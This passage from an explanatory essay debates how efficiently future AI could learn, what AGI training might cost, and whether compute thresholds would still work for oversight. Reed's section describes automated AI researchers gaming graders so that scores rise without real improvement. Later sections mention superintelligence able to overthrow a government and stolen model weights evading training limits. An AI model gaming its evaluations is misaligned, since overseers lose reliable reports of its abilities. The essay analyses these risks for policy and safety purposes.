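Knoche doubts that the brain's rule for adjusting its connections would help much on a chip. Nobody knows the rule, but the candidates neuroscientists have proposed are designed for slow, noisy cells with little central coordination. On ordinary hardware, they don't work as well as the standard method for training neural networks. Inborn drives probably help people learn. Curiosity may be simple enough to program by hand, as in Agent57, but recreating subtler drives could take a lot of computing.

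Knoche concludes that training an AGI probably takes at least a thousand times the compute of the best consumer chip. Knoche doesn't say how long that chip would run, but if we assume a year, a thousand RTX 4090s would do 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The prices below assume a data-centre chip that rents for $2 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Training run | Compute | Price of the compute |
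|---|---|---|
| One gaming card for 20 years, with the extra hundredfold saving | 5 × 10^20 FLOP | $700 |
| One gaming card for 20 years | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | $70,000 |
| Central estimate for a human lifetime | 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million |
| A thousand gaming cards for a year | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.6 million |
| Largest runs of 2025 | over 10^26 FLOP | over $140 million |

Even the thousand-card figure is nearly 40 times smaller than the figure for the largest runs. But Knoche gives it as a minimum, and expects most known remedies to raise total compute above what frontier models use today.

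In a reply to the essay, Byrnes wrote that the forecast rests mainly on how much computing the brain does and only partly on how little data it needs. Most of the argument would therefore hold even if the gap in data needs were explained away. Byrnes also argued that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

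Knoche agreed that nobody can yet do this, and suggested a weaker test. Knoche thought a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 would have a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. The enlarged model would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. Nobody has run either experiment.

Knoche's survey is good evidence about known methods, but it can't rule out an unknown one. Saving data also doesn't always take more compute. FlashSAC learned to control a humanoid robot in much less simulated time than PPO, and some algorithms have reduced both the experience and the compute needed. But none of these savings comes close to the thousandfold or greater reduction that Byrnes expects.

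A new paradigm might also resemble current methods more than the name suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. A reader commented on *Foom & Doom 1* that developers could combine a brain-like method with 10^26 FLOP of imitation. The combination would probably perform better than the brain-like method alone, so the leading companies might spend as much as ever even after someone finds an efficient learner.

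### The Bitter Lesson and the bet on experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for relying on computing power in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers who built human knowledge into their programs made quick progress but eventually lost to those who used general methods, mainly search and learning, with ever more computing power. On this view, EMPA's hand-written language for games is a dead end, even if EMPA quickly learns the games that language can describe.

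Sutton's argument is about which methods benefit from more computing and doesn't imply that a learner should waste its experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argued that text written by people will increasingly limit AI. They want agents to plan with world models and to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from the effects of their actions.

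Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind until 2026, has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue this. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the company raised over $1 billion in April 2026 with no product. Silver's favourite precedent is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself and beat the best conventional chess program without studying any human games.

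AlphaZero is a poor example of cheap learning, though. By Byrnes's figure, it played about 40 million games against itself, which is about 220 times as many as a person would play in 50 years at ten games a day. That was affordable because a computer can simulate chess perfectly at almost no cost. To learn medicine or management, a learner without human text to start from would need a similarly cheap source of experience, or a much better way of learning from expensive experience.

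Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is pursuing world models and told an interviewer that the field is "not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). A world-model design called JEPA predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel or word, so it can ignore details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves behind a car. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had never seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion.

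General world models still need much more data to improve. The head of Odyssey, a company that builds them, compared today's versions to GPT-2. Useful recordings are also harder to find than text, and some companies pay people to wear cameras while they cook or do laundry. Building world models may therefore require expensive data collection first, even though they are meant to reduce the need for data.

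The leaders of larger laboratories are less committed to a single answer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees roughly a 50% chance that AGI still requires one or two big ideas. Transformer, a publication on AI, reports that most leading researchers expect more data and compute to keep improving models in the near future. The large sums invested in alternatives show how seriously some people take them, but not that any of them will make learning cheaper.

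### When waste is affordable

A company may have little reason to care how inefficiently its model learns if billions of people use the result. *The data black hole at the center of AI* illustrates this with an imaginary person who has to read every public software project on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training that person would be pointless, because they would be near retirement before they started work and could work on only one project at a time. A model that learns just as inefficiently can be very profitable, because its developer can run as many copies as customers will pay for.

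A model that has already learned a task needs no further practice, so n is zero in the cost formula and only F/T remains. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that teaching a model a skill costs $30 million. If training a person costs $10,000 and that person uses the skill 10,000 times, the training costs $1 per use. The model's training cost falls to $1 per use after 30 million uses.

| Invented example | Uses before retraining | Model's training cost per use |
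|---|---|---|
| A common office task | 1 billion | 3 cents |
| A specialist's task | 10 million | $3 |
| One firm's in-house software | 100,000 | $300 |

The figures leave out wages and the cost of running the model. Even so, an inefficient learner is clearly better suited to common tasks than to rare ones.

A skill also has to stay useful long enough to recover its training cost. T is the number of uses per month multiplied by the number of months before the model needs retraining. At a million uses a month, recovering the cost at the human price takes 30 months. If a change in the law makes the skill obsolete after a year, training will have cost $2.50 per use, and a person who needs only an afternoon to read the new rules is cheaper.

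For some skills, so little data exists that only a sample-efficient learner could acquire them, whatever the developer spends. If only 30 patients have ever had a particular disease, a learner that needs 10,000 cases will fail, no matter how widely the developer could spread the cost. The same problem arises in a new scientific field or in a company's first month in a new market.

These exceptions may not protect many jobs. Knoche argues that models could remain a hundred times less data-efficient than people and still automate work quickly. People would keep an advantage only where automation costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than a model can adapt. But in June 2026, *The data black hole at the center of AI* listed software engineering as one of the jobs that regularly present unfamiliar problems. Patel offered to bet that demand for human software engineers would be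 higher in 2028, largely because AI would make their work more valuable.

### Using scale to find the shortcut

Patel says the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Tom Davidson defends a version of this in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He expects today's data-intensive methods to produce AI systems that match human AI researchers. These systems would then improve AI software faster and faster inside a data centre, a process called a software intelligence explosion. One result would be a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as people, which could learn most real jobs.

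Davidson argues that a learning algorithm developed on computer tasks could also work elsewhere, and that people who doubt this confuse trained networks with the algorithms that train them. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both. Engineers designed the transformer for text, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. Automated researchers could develop methods on mathematics and programming, test them on unfamiliar accounting software or the computer game World of Warcraft, and keep only the ones that transfer.

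The resulting learner would still need experience of real jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience. Davidson guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion, although some firms might refuse to share the data that gives them an advantage.

Some evidence already suggests that machines can find useful learning rules. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind used a second network to set an agent's learning targets, instead of writing them by hand as in DQN. The second network takes the agent's predictions, actions and rewards as input and produces the target for its next update. It is itself adjusted so that the agents trained with it get more reward. The rule discovered on 57 Atari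 games outperformed the best hand-designed ones and also worked in environments that weren't used to discover it. The rule transferred better when it was discovered on a wider variety of environments.

This supports Davidson's claim that learning rules can transfer. But it is far from an automated researcher, because people designed the search and the agents, and the main tests used much more practice than a person would need.

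Reed (2026) objects in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most skills need practice on real problems, which a data centre doesn't have. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject nearly half of the software repairs that automatic graders accept on one popular test. Automated researchers that judged their methods only by such tests could see scores rise without much improvement in real work.

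Reed adds that better sample efficiency is useless where there is no data to learn from. Programmers leave behind their code, but most other workers leave only descriptions of what they did. Training data can include any amount of advice about negotiation without a record of the moves in a single one. Some information, such as whether customers will buy a new product, doesn't exist until someone acts.

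The two essays agree that a general AI will need real experience. They disagree mainly about whether researchers can identify a good learning algorithm before they have much of that experience. Reed doubts it, and notes that brains evolved in response to a varied set of real problems. Davidson thinks the range of computer tasks is already wide enough, and that researchers have an advantage over evolution because they can deliberately test for transfer, whereas brains were never selected for their ability to do physics. GPT-6 Astra's success on unfamiliar private games somewhat supports Davidson's view, but those games had fixed rules and unambiguous results, unlike the situations that worry Reed.

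Davidson also concedes that several things could slow the process. Current models understand transformers because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use them. No such material would exist for a newly invented method, so an inefficient learner might struggle to use its own discovery. Davidson would be surprised if problems with data more than doubled the time needed. A shortage of compute could be more serious. If algorithmic improvements depend on ever-larger training runs, progress might be only half as fast with a fixed supply of chips, which could prevent it from accelerating at all.

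Byrnes expects people to find the new method, using language models as research tools like search engines and programming libraries. In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer the objection that somebody would have found the method already. This famous conjecture about prime numbers was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and Byrnes noted that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. The comparison explains how people could have missed a simple learning method, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

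### Forecasts that depend on the answer

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every area, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

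Patel attributes the change to debates with others and to AI's rapid progress in areas where a program can check the answer. The change doesn't mean that Patel now thinks models learn efficiently. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel recalled arguing for a year and a half that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and still rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could simply take over all office work. The new forecast depends on inefficient learners being good enough at AI research to produce the next advance.

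Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an interview from 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an April 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more powerful engines. If the comparison holds, a cheaper learning algorithm would remove only one of several obstacles.

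Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Beating a newly released game would be good evidence of human-like sample efficiency if the AI needed only a few hours of play, but not if it needed millions of practice runs.

Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and later in the US government, also thinks superintelligence could arrive very soon. In *Paul Christiano*, published on 16 November 2026, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows development. Byrnes, who expects the cheapest training, guessed in June 2025 that brain-like AGI would probably take 5 to 25 years, so between 2030 and 2050. An early date therefore doesn't imply a cheap method, since the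 people who expect superintelligence soonest mostly expect it to come from today's enormous data centres.

### What cheap training would mean for limits on compute

Governments can monitor the largest training runs because these need big data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. Some laws single out models for extra scrutiny based on their training compute. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A California law from 2025 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP.

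Even ordinary progress weakens a fixed compute threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. If they cut it tenfold a year, the same drop will take one year. Regulators can lower the threshold, but each reduction makes the rules apply to more developers.

Byrnes's learner would need 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 200 times less than the European compute threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a huge amount of ordinary computing. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train such a system once the method was known, and thinks that monitoring the largest data centres would then help only slightly.

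Knoche thinks limits on training compute would remain useful, because training an AGI would still be far beyond what a person could do with a gaming computer. But a thousand gaming cards running for a year would use only about a quarter of the compute set by the European threshold. If Knoche's minimum were enough to train an AGI, regulators could still look for the hardware, but the present legal threshold would not cover the run.

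It is harder to control who runs a trained model than who trains one. Knoche thinks a finished AGI might fit on a consumer chip even if training it required a data centre, though it probably couldn't improve itself much on that hardware. In 2023 Byrnes argued that trained weights would leak sooner or later, and that many people could afford to modify a stolen model. If so, limits on training compute might delay the spread of AGI without preventing it.

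Those who own many chips would keep some advantage even if learning became cheap, since they could run more copies or train larger versions. That advantage could matter a great deal in economic competition, but Byrnes argues that it would do little to protect against a small group whose AI could design a pandemic. His reason is that the harm depends on what that AI can do, not on how it compares with bigger ones.

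If a better algorithm could replace most of the compute, policy would have to address research as well as hardware. Christiano wants the leading laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets from theft. A pause could work for a method developed inside a few companies, but it would do much less to stop the kind of discovery Byrnes expects, which could come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results.
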